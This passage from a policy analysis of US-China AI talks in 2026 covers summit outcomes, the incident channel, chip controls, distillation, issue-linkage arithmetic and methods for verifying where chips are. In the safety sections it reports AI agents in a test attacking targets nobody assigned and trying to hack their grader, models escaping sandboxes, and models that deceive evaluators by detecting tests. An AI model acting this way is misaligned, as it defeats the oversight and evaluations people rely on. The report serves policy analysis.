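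Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the visiting Americans. The two presidents created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage ordinary commercial disputes. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that they discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned their competition over it. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, noted in June that the summit had produced no new export controls or tariffs.

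The main result on AI, which officials announced in remarks, is a planned dialogue between the two governments. Bessent said it would take place, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but he gave no agenda or date for the dialogue.

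The two governments' accounts of trade differed more. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) identifies disagreements about commercial deals and the next steps on rare-earth controls. For example, the White House announced more than $17 billion in annual Chinese purchases of farm goods, which China had not confirmed. But in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, called the differences minor.

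The two governments have agreed on a phrase that they may interpret differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adopted Xi's expression "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi takes this to include keeping competition within "proper limits". Chinese officials can therefore treat a new chip rule as a breach of the understanding, while American officials can say they never promised to stop competing.

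### Chengdu and New York

Officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and complained that Chinese developers were collecting the output of leading American models. They warned that some of this could be intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

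The only account of the Chinese reply comes from an American official, and the Chinese government has not confirmed it. The offer is less generous than it sounds, because American courts have not decided whether distilling a model's answers is theft. Chinese regulators could wait for proof that the Americans would struggle to provide. The offer would be more useful against fake accounts, where the American legal case is stronger.

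He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September, 12 days after the American security agencies published their advisory on distillation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, has one sentence about AI in its text. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce, later said the meeting was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, which was holding its eighth round. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the negotiators also discussed tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur truce.

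Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Neither government published an agenda for the AI part, so it is unclear whether the negotiators discussed chips or distillation, or only the dangers of AI.

### Washington, September 2026

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 and 25 September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi's remarks did not suggest that he agreed. He said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

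The presidents agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising that "the next exchange" would take place by November. The word "next" suggests that the White House counted the New York talks as the start of the dialogue.

The Chinese statement also announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but used different names. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two names mean the same thing as long as Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could cause confusion in a written agreement, where a Chinese negotiator might argue that a "super intelligence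 incident" excludes an accident with an ordinary model.

According to CBS News, China's one-page statement gave few details but said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The presidents extended the trade truce by two months, from 10 November to about 10 January 2027. The White House was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels". Neither CBS News nor The Korea Times lists any results on chip controls or distillation.

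Trump refused to share AI technology with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, and he accused China of wanting to stop American progress. His refusal does not rule out warnings about accidents, but it could limit them, because an American official who explained how a model had escaped its restrictions might reveal something about how it worked.

Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but officials left most of this incident channel undefined. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear who would have to report an attack with an open-weight model. If criminals in a third country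 used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model to break into an American bank, Chinese officials might not know about it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out more ambitious aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

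Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had released its remote-access rule only days earlier, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The meeting went ahead even though China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the rule.

Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day in a CNBC interview. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as requiring human involvement before any major military operation.

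These formulations differ in scope. A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing between two targets, while a rule about launching major operations would let a commander approve an attack and leave the individual targets to software. The narrower reading seems more likely, since both countries are developing autonomous weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so even a broad promise might not change American practice much.

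The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific, and it describes what Xi wanted the two countries to do rather than what they had agreed. The governments do not appear to have published a joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither had explained how the arrangement would work. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement but has weaker evidence behind it, because in Lima both governments recorded the same commitment.

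Trump's remarks on regulation were mixed. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and told reporters at the White House that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not specify any guardrails beyond the military understanding Bessent had described.

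The Americans did not offer to relax the chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", The Straits Times reported. He also said Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia amid spying allegations, had not come up in the presidents' meeting. He presented the military understanding as separate from competition over AI. He said American laboratories needed "access to the best chips" to keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*.

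### Whether the November dialogue took place

The two governments had promised another exchange by November, but as of early December neither appears to have announced a separate session. They may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House was referring to that meeting, and Bessent's speech also connected the dialogue with Shenzhen. Alternatively, officials may have met privately or missed the deadline.

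The work Bessent described requires more than a conversation between presidents. Officials have to compare test methods, decide what counts as a serious incident and give the other side a phone number that someone will answer at night. No public account shows that officials did any of this in November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of an event on 23 November, describes the dialogue and the incident channel as still "moving forward".

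### AI under the trade mechanism

The AI talks appear to have moved from a diplomatic channel to an economic one, a distinction Wang Yi drew in an interview that China's Foreign Ministry published after the Beijing summit. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 and announced the new dialogue in May 2026, but China's Ministry of Commerce reported the dialogue's first session as part of the trade consultations. The White House has not described the talks as part of the trade mechanism, so the arrangement may not be permanent.

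The trade negotiators have the power to make deals. Bessent oversees sanctions, and his department helped direct the remote-access rule. He Lifeng is China's lead trade negotiator, and its Ministry of Commerce administers rare-earth licences and has proposed licensing the export of large models. The trade negotiators have held eight rounds of talks since spring 2025, while the 2024 delegations met once.

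The economic officials leading the talks have less expertise in AI safety. The Chinese delegation in 2024, by contrast, included officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Xinhua names only He, Bessent and Greer in its account of the New York talks, though technical staff may have attended. Defence officials would also have to take part if the governments wanted to turn the Shenzhen understanding into rules for their armed forces.

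Including AI in the trade talks also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. If the truce collapses in January, the negotiators may stop meeting, and the AI dialogue could stop too. The diplomatic channel is also vulnerable to other disputes. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The new Board of Trade handles only non-sensitive goods, such as farm products and holiday decorations, so the chip dispute remains a matter for Bessent, He and the two presidents.

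### Unofficial expert talks

Universities and think tanks have kept talking when governments would not. Their talks, known as Track Two, bring together academics, retired officers and former officials, who can raise sensitive subjects without committing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University, for example, began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary, because a term such as "human control" can mean different things in English and Chinese.

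Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits this work for the Lima statement. He told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among experts. Shanahan took part in such talks, so he may overstate their influence, but a similar process had worked shortly before. After China cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, Americans used unofficial meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on what subjects. Sarah Beran, a former diplomat who was then the top China official on the National Security Council, says the government took those ideas into the formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the military talks.

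Shanahan has also noticed a change among the Chinese participants, who now tell him that AI is too important not to discuss, even though China has not caught up in some areas. China's official delegation in Geneva had treated the most serious risks as theoretical. The experts do not speak for their government, but Xi's repeated calls for human control suggest that some of their concern has reached the leadership, or that the leadership has allowed them to express it.

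Unofficial talks cannot settle the disputes over chips or distillation, because the participants have no power over licences or sanctions. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in talks on economics and AI, says such talks can clarify each side's red lines and help prepare for negotiations, but need some support from both governments. Some participants complain that the Trump administration is less engaged than its predecessors. American companies have not always helped either. In September several called for a global agreement to slow development of the most advanced AI, and the proposal was poorly received in China.

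## Whether safety should be negotiated together with chips and copying

Chinese officials now name some of the dangers that their delegation dismissed as academic in Geneva in 2024. The two governments could therefore work on safety while they continue to disagree over chips and distillation, or they could use one subject to get concessions on another.

### Dangers that both governments have named

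The Indian Express reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the talks to cover AI agents that nobody can control and threats from non-state groups, including cyberattacks. On 1 September, China's internet regulator called for vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach.

The most detailed Chinese list of dangerous AI behaviours is in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which covers models that deceive evaluators, escape from tests or improve themselves. The standards committee that wrote it published the first version in September 2024 and made preventing loss of control one of the principles in the second version a year later. China's official thinking has therefore changed considerably since the Geneva talks, at least in its published documents.

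A model deceives its evaluators if it behaves better in a test than it would in ordinary use, or performs a task badly to hide what it can do. It can do this without a long-term plan, because training may have taught it to respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Bessent does not appear to have mentioned this danger in public, but it affects his proposal that the two countries compare ways of testing models before release. A government can't rely on another country's test results if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

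All of these concerns came up together in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. That is a guess about future models, but the July attack did happen, and a similar one could easily hit a Chinese company.

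The two governments still don't mean quite the same thing by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China's binding rules on generative AI deal with political content as well as technical failures. American officials count censorship among the faults of Chinese models. A broad promise to cooperate on "AI safety" could therefore commit each government to something the other objects to. The technology analyst Poe Zhao suggests starting with incident warnings, uncontrollable agents and misuse by hackers, which would avoid most of this problem.

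### How linking issues can produce a deal

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained the attraction of issue linkage in a 1979 article, *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*. A government will normally refuse an agreement that leaves its country worse off, even if the other country would gain more than the first would lose. The winner could pay the loser in cash, but such payments are politically awkward. Negotiators can instead combine two agreements, one favouring each country.

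Suppose the US government considers easing the chip controls, and the Chinese government considers a commitment to stop unauthorised distillation and test its companies' models. The values here are invented to show how the argument works:

| Measure | Value to the US | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| The US eases chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| China commits to act on distillation and testing | +5 | −3 |
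| Both | +2 | +2 |

The US would refuse a deal that only eased the controls, and China would refuse a deal that only included its commitment. A deal with both measures would leave each country better off by 2.

In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius, who had worked on the Law of the Sea negotiations, showed that adding an issue can destroy an agreement as well as create one. If Chinese negotiators also demanded an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, and the US valued that at −4, the package would go from a gain of 2 to a loss of 2 for the US.

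Negotiators' reasons for linking the issues also matter. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, a negotiator connects unrelated subjects to gain leverage, as when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had put the H20 chip in the trade deal "with the magnets". In substantive linkage, the parties accept that the subjects affect one another and that reaching a shared goal requires handling them together. Haas thought substantive linkage depended on knowledge that both sides accepted.

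Chips, copying and safety affect one another, but the two governments disagree about what follows from this. An American negotiator who considers distillation a safety problem may think she is making a substantive link, while her Chinese counterpart sees a tactical one.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The table assumes that both governments do what they promise. If China carries out its commitment with probability p, and the US gets nothing when it doesn't, the expected American gain is:

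5p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.6. American officials would probably start with a low estimate of p. According to the Los Angeles Times, many in Washington think in hindsight that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity agreement with Beijing put American companies at a disadvantage.

If China acts first, it likewise needs the probability that the US will deliver to be above 0.6. The administration's reversal over the H20 shows how quickly American policy can change, and Congress could take the decision away from the president. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that lawmakers will attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, and that Democrats will investigate Nvidia once they control both chambers.

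The calculation also assumes that the US cares only about its own gain. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Someone who believes this will count part of China's gain as an American loss. If the US subtracts k times China's net gain of 2, the package is worth this much to it with full compliance:

2 − 2k

At k = 1 the package is worth nothing, because the US resents every Chinese gain as much as it values an equal gain of its own. Doubts about compliance make this worse, since a China that breaks its promise keeps the chips and also avoids the cost of its commitment. Its expected gain is then 5 − 3p, and the US needs:

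5p − 3 − k(5 − 3p) > 0

| k | Value to the US with full compliance | Probability of compliance the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Above 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Above 85% |
| 1 | 0 | No probability is high enough |

The US will therefore demand near certainty even if it cares only moderately about its relative position. This may explain Washington's attitude better than any particular estimate of Chinese honesty.

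Timing is also a problem, because the US would make its concession in advance while China would deliver its side over years. Chips that have arrived in China stay there, but a Chinese developer that has stopped distilling Claude can start again the next day. If China instead promised to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models in return for chips, it could irreversibly break that promise with a single release.

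The US could reduce its risk by offering rented computing power instead of chips. Suppose it noticed a violation early enough to cut off access after losing 1 instead of 3. Its expected gain would be:

2p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The US would then need a probability of only about 0.33. The Chinese developer would keep whatever it had trained by then, but it could not use the chips for the next model. Rental is also a large enough concession to interest Beijing. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that about two-fifths of China's AI computing power came through the cloud loophole that the November rule aims to close. It also says Chinese companies may now rent chips inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. American officials could cut off that access more easily than access in Malaysia.

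It is doubtful that China would value chips at +5 if Beijing doesn't want them. If the US offered more H200s and China valued them at only 3, China's net gain would be zero and the trade would fail even if the two sides trusted each other completely.

### Keeping safety separate

At a Brookings event in October, several specialists recommended small steps that don't depend on any chip licence. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, rather than by negotiating detailed rules on what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to build secure sandboxes and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Neither country would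 have to accept limits on its own development.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said arms control was the wrong framework for now. He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so they should begin with standards and guidelines.

Separation protects cooperation that both countries already want. Suppose an incident channel is worth 1 to each, and the exchange of chips for commitments, worth 2 to each, has a 30% chance of success. If the governments set up the channel anyway, each can expect:

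1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6

If the two governments make the channel part of the package, each gets 3 when the package succeeds and nothing when it fails. Linking them is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 53% (1.6 ÷ 3). Threatening to give up an emergency phone line is unlikely to do that, because both governments would lose by carrying out the threat.

The two governments came close to this separation in September. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the US had taken export controls "that are national security issues" out of the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results from the summit, including the AI dialogue but not export controls. Chan found the omission strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. He thinks Beijing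 has become more confident that it can build its own chip industry.

The arrangement held under greater strain in November, when the summit went ahead despite the remote-access rule and the spying allegations involving Nvidia. The rule came out hours before Bessent left for Asia, where he was due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Bessent planned to raise the allegations, while Trump was not expected to mention them to Xi.

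But the article also noted that the talks had produced few tangible results, so China had little to suspend. GZERO Media thinks the administration designed the rule to avoid antagonising China too much. A sanction on Alibaba or DeepSeek during a working safety programme would be a better test of whether safety can be kept separate from chips and copying.

Separate talks can deal with subjects from which both countries gain, such as warnings and test methods. They are much less likely to stop unauthorised distillation, because stopping it would hurt Chinese developers and mostly benefit American companies.

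### Trading restrictions for restraint

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the position that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the US use the threat of "throttling" China to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Chip controls are the most obvious means of throttling.

This differs from offering chips as a reward, because the US gives something up only if China agrees to restrain its own developers, and otherwise the pressure continues or increases. That makes the proposal more attractive to Americans who worry about their country's position relative to China. But it works only if Chinese leaders believe that the US can hold them back and that it would stop doing so after a deal. Confidence in Huawei's chips would make them less likely to believe the first.

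Chinese officials may also doubt that the US would accept parity. An offer to slow down together is the kind of proposal that, in Jake Sullivan's experience, they see as a "trap". If both countries slowed by the same amount today, the American lead would remain. An American negotiator would consider that fair, but a Chinese negotiator could see it as agreeing to stay behind.

There is a similar suspicion in the US. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and gets easier terms in negotiations as a result. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks, says that China's lag in AI is not a strategic choice, and that some Chinese developers have said they may never catch up. If he is right, the US could get a lot in return for easing the controls, but it would also be helping a competitor out of real trouble.

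China can also link chips to other issues. It supplies rare earths for American weapons and, as Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, many of the components in American data centres. An American threat to tighten chip controls could therefore lead to a shortage of magnets, as it did in 2025. Even if the US decides to keep chips out of the safety talks, it can't unilaterally separate them from trade.

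### Slowing down within the American lead

Amodei agrees that developers need to slow down, but he wants to keep the chip controls and does not want companies to stop training models. His September essay proposes a three-part plan. AI companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

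The chip controls matter because Amodei wants any slowdown in democracies to be "limited by the lead" they have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He argues that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the same risks of losing control and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore opposes selling China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and wants action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. NDTV reports that he would like the lead to be "as large as possible".

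His argument is easiest to follow in months. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They would make six months' progress at their old rate. If Chinese developers kept up the old American rate, they would make 12, and the lead would shrink to:

7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month

A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates put the present lead at four to eight months, so by his rule American companies can't slow down for that long unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Anthropic has argued that action on export controls and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. But Amodei thinks the dangerous period has already begun, so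 a lead that arrives in 2028 may come too late.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a partial way out. It argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from following American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that have already proved themselves and learn from published research. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. If Chinese developers in the example above fell to three-quarters speed, they would make nine months' progress and the American lead would be:

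7 + 6 − 9 = 4 months

The article concludes that the US could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. That conclusion is encouraging for anyone who wants slower development, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how much China gains by following. The article also considers having companies wait longer before releasing finished models. That would deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy, though it would do less about accidents inside the companies. Salib and Goldstein note that the recent escapes from sandboxes involved unreleased models.

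Amodei's position on China has changed little since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) summarises the aim as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomes the incident hotline that the White House agreed with Beijing. He therefore supports separating the subjects to the extent that the US would ask for cooperation on safety without offering chips in return. His company has a commercial interest in the measures he recommends.

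Critics doubt that Beijing would cooperate on these terms. Shultz argues that Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country whose help the US most needs, and that distillation is a commercial matter. He also objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Framework 3.0 supports Shultz on that point, though it is non-binding and so is weak evidence of what Chinese developers do.

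Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead is for. A country may have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and engineers to turn it into military power. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report on whether Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. There is no evidence that Chinese leaders are considering this. Still, the possibility is a serious objection to making the lead as large as possible, because the extra months of lead are supposed to reduce the danger.

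### The controls as an obstacle to trust

Chinese officials object to combining cooperation with restriction. On 14 September, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the US. The spokesman answered that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Indian Express. He did not reject a slowdown as such. If a safety proposal is also meant to preserve the American lead, Zhao expects Beijing to judge it partly by its competitive effects.

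The state-run Global Times more bluntly called the slowdown plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chen Jing, of a Beijing research institute on technology and strategy, makes a milder economic case in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). He says competition can speed up innovation, but chip controls risk raising costs and splitting supply chains.

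Some Western critics share part of this view. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci concedes that Amodei may be right about export controls but thinks that putting them first, and using phrases such as "grave danger", leaves little room for negotiation. He would start with what both countries stand to lose.

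The controls make Chinese officials more suspicious, but they haven't prevented agreement. The two governments reached the Lima and Shenzhen understandings and agreed on the incident channel with the controls in place. But these agreements required little of either government, so they don't show that China would accept more demanding commitments under the same conditions.

Easing the controls on the H200 has not obviously built trust either. A Chinese official could fairly reply that selling one older chip, under many conditions, was hardly a test of what real relief would achieve. But that means the US would have to take a much larger risk to find out.

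### Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev faced a similar choice about a technology in which the US was ahead. President Ronald Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. When the two met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, including removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev made the whole package conditional on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

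In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme. The two leaders signed a treaty that December, although SDI continued, and by mid-1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Gorbachev changed his mind partly because Soviet scientists, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, had argued that the Soviet Union could counter a missile-defence system fairly cheaply. Once SDI looked less threatening, he had less reason to hold up other agreements over it.

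If Chan is right about Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips, Chinese leaders may now be in a similar position. They could cooperate on safety while the American controls remain, because they expect the controls to matter less each year. The November rule might reverse this if it damages Chinese developers as much as Moonshot fears.

The comparison is less helpful for distillation. Both countries wanted to get rid of the missiles, so they could agree on the treaty separately from other issues, and inspectors could count how many each destroyed. A Chinese crackdown on distillation would mainly benefit American companies, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

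Linking two issues in a negotiation can help when a limit on either makes a limit on the other easier to accept. This happened in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Falcucci notes that Amodei also mentions. The Soviet Union at first wanted to limit only missile defences, but the US insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, because each country would build more of them if the other could shoot some down. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate both together, and a year later they signed a treaty on defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In AI, computing power and model testing come closest to this, since American officials might license a large cluster for a Chinese developer more readily if they knew how it would test the model it trained there.

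## What a joint agreement could contain and how it could be checked

Under a joint agreement, the United States could license large clusters of American chips to Chinese developers that show where the chips are and what they are used for. The two governments could also agree on a rule about distillation, test powerful models in the same way before developers publish the weights, and warn each other about more kinds of incident. Officials and researchers have suggested parts of such an agreement, but nobody appears to have published a complete one, so anyone assessing the idea has to fill in some of the details.

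| Term | The US gains | The US gives up | China gains | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or cloud access in return for reporting | Knowledge of how Chinese developers use American chips | Part of its lead in computing power | Legal access to better chips | Secrecy about its data centres |
| A rule on distillation | Chinese action against fake accounts | Some freedom to impose sanctions | A written list of permitted uses | Cheap training data |
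| Tests before publication | Fewer dangerous models in circulation | Its developers' freedom to publish untested models | The same protection, and a standard that also binds American companies | Fast releases, and some users abroad |
| Wider incident notices | Earlier warnings | Silence about its own accidents and thefts | Earlier warnings | Silence about its own accidents and thefts |

### Chips in return for reporting

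BIS already requires applicants for an H200 licence to list the intended remote users in China. A broader agreement could let Chinese companies buy or rent more computing power if the data centres involved reported the location, number and main uses of their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten ways to check such reports and suggests that governments could later use these methods to monitor agreements on AI.

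A cheap way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that identifies them. A trusted computer at a known address (a landmark server) sends the chip a random challenge over the internet, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

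If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so an answer from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the same test with several servers. Each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

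A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because the signal may have taken an indirect route or the operator may have deliberately delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could take over a landmark server. The method cannot find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, since chips have to be running to answer. But it is inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

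Location matters most for chips that a company has bought. When chips are rented, officials usually know which building they are in and want to find out who the customer is. Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster with Chinese ties. Within China, a delay measurement could not distinguish a company's data centre from a military laboratory in the same city.

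Inspectors could do so by visiting and comparing serial numbers with the export records. They would not need to check every chip. If a share f of the chips is missing and the inspectors pick n at random from a large data centre, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% of the chips missing, a sample of 60 gives them a 95% chance.

Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers, and that one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work. They also suggest having the owner send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within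 24 to 48 hours, though Beijing would probably prefer a neutral laboratory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. Even so, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) argues that giving inspectors access can often replace technical checks that do not work yet.

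Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world. A device there would store a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) of all the traffic. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Neither government would have to trust a processor from the other country. But the method is still a research proposal, and a Chinese developer might worry that answering the inspectors would reveal its training data.

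None of these checks would cover chips that China smuggles in or makes itself, so the US would learn about the chips it had licensed but not about China's total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 13 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before other controls do, as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

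A location check could detect a moved chip within days, whereas inspectors might need months to discover a disguised training run. The US could then end a rental immediately, but it could not recover chips it had sold. In either case, the developer would keep the model.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

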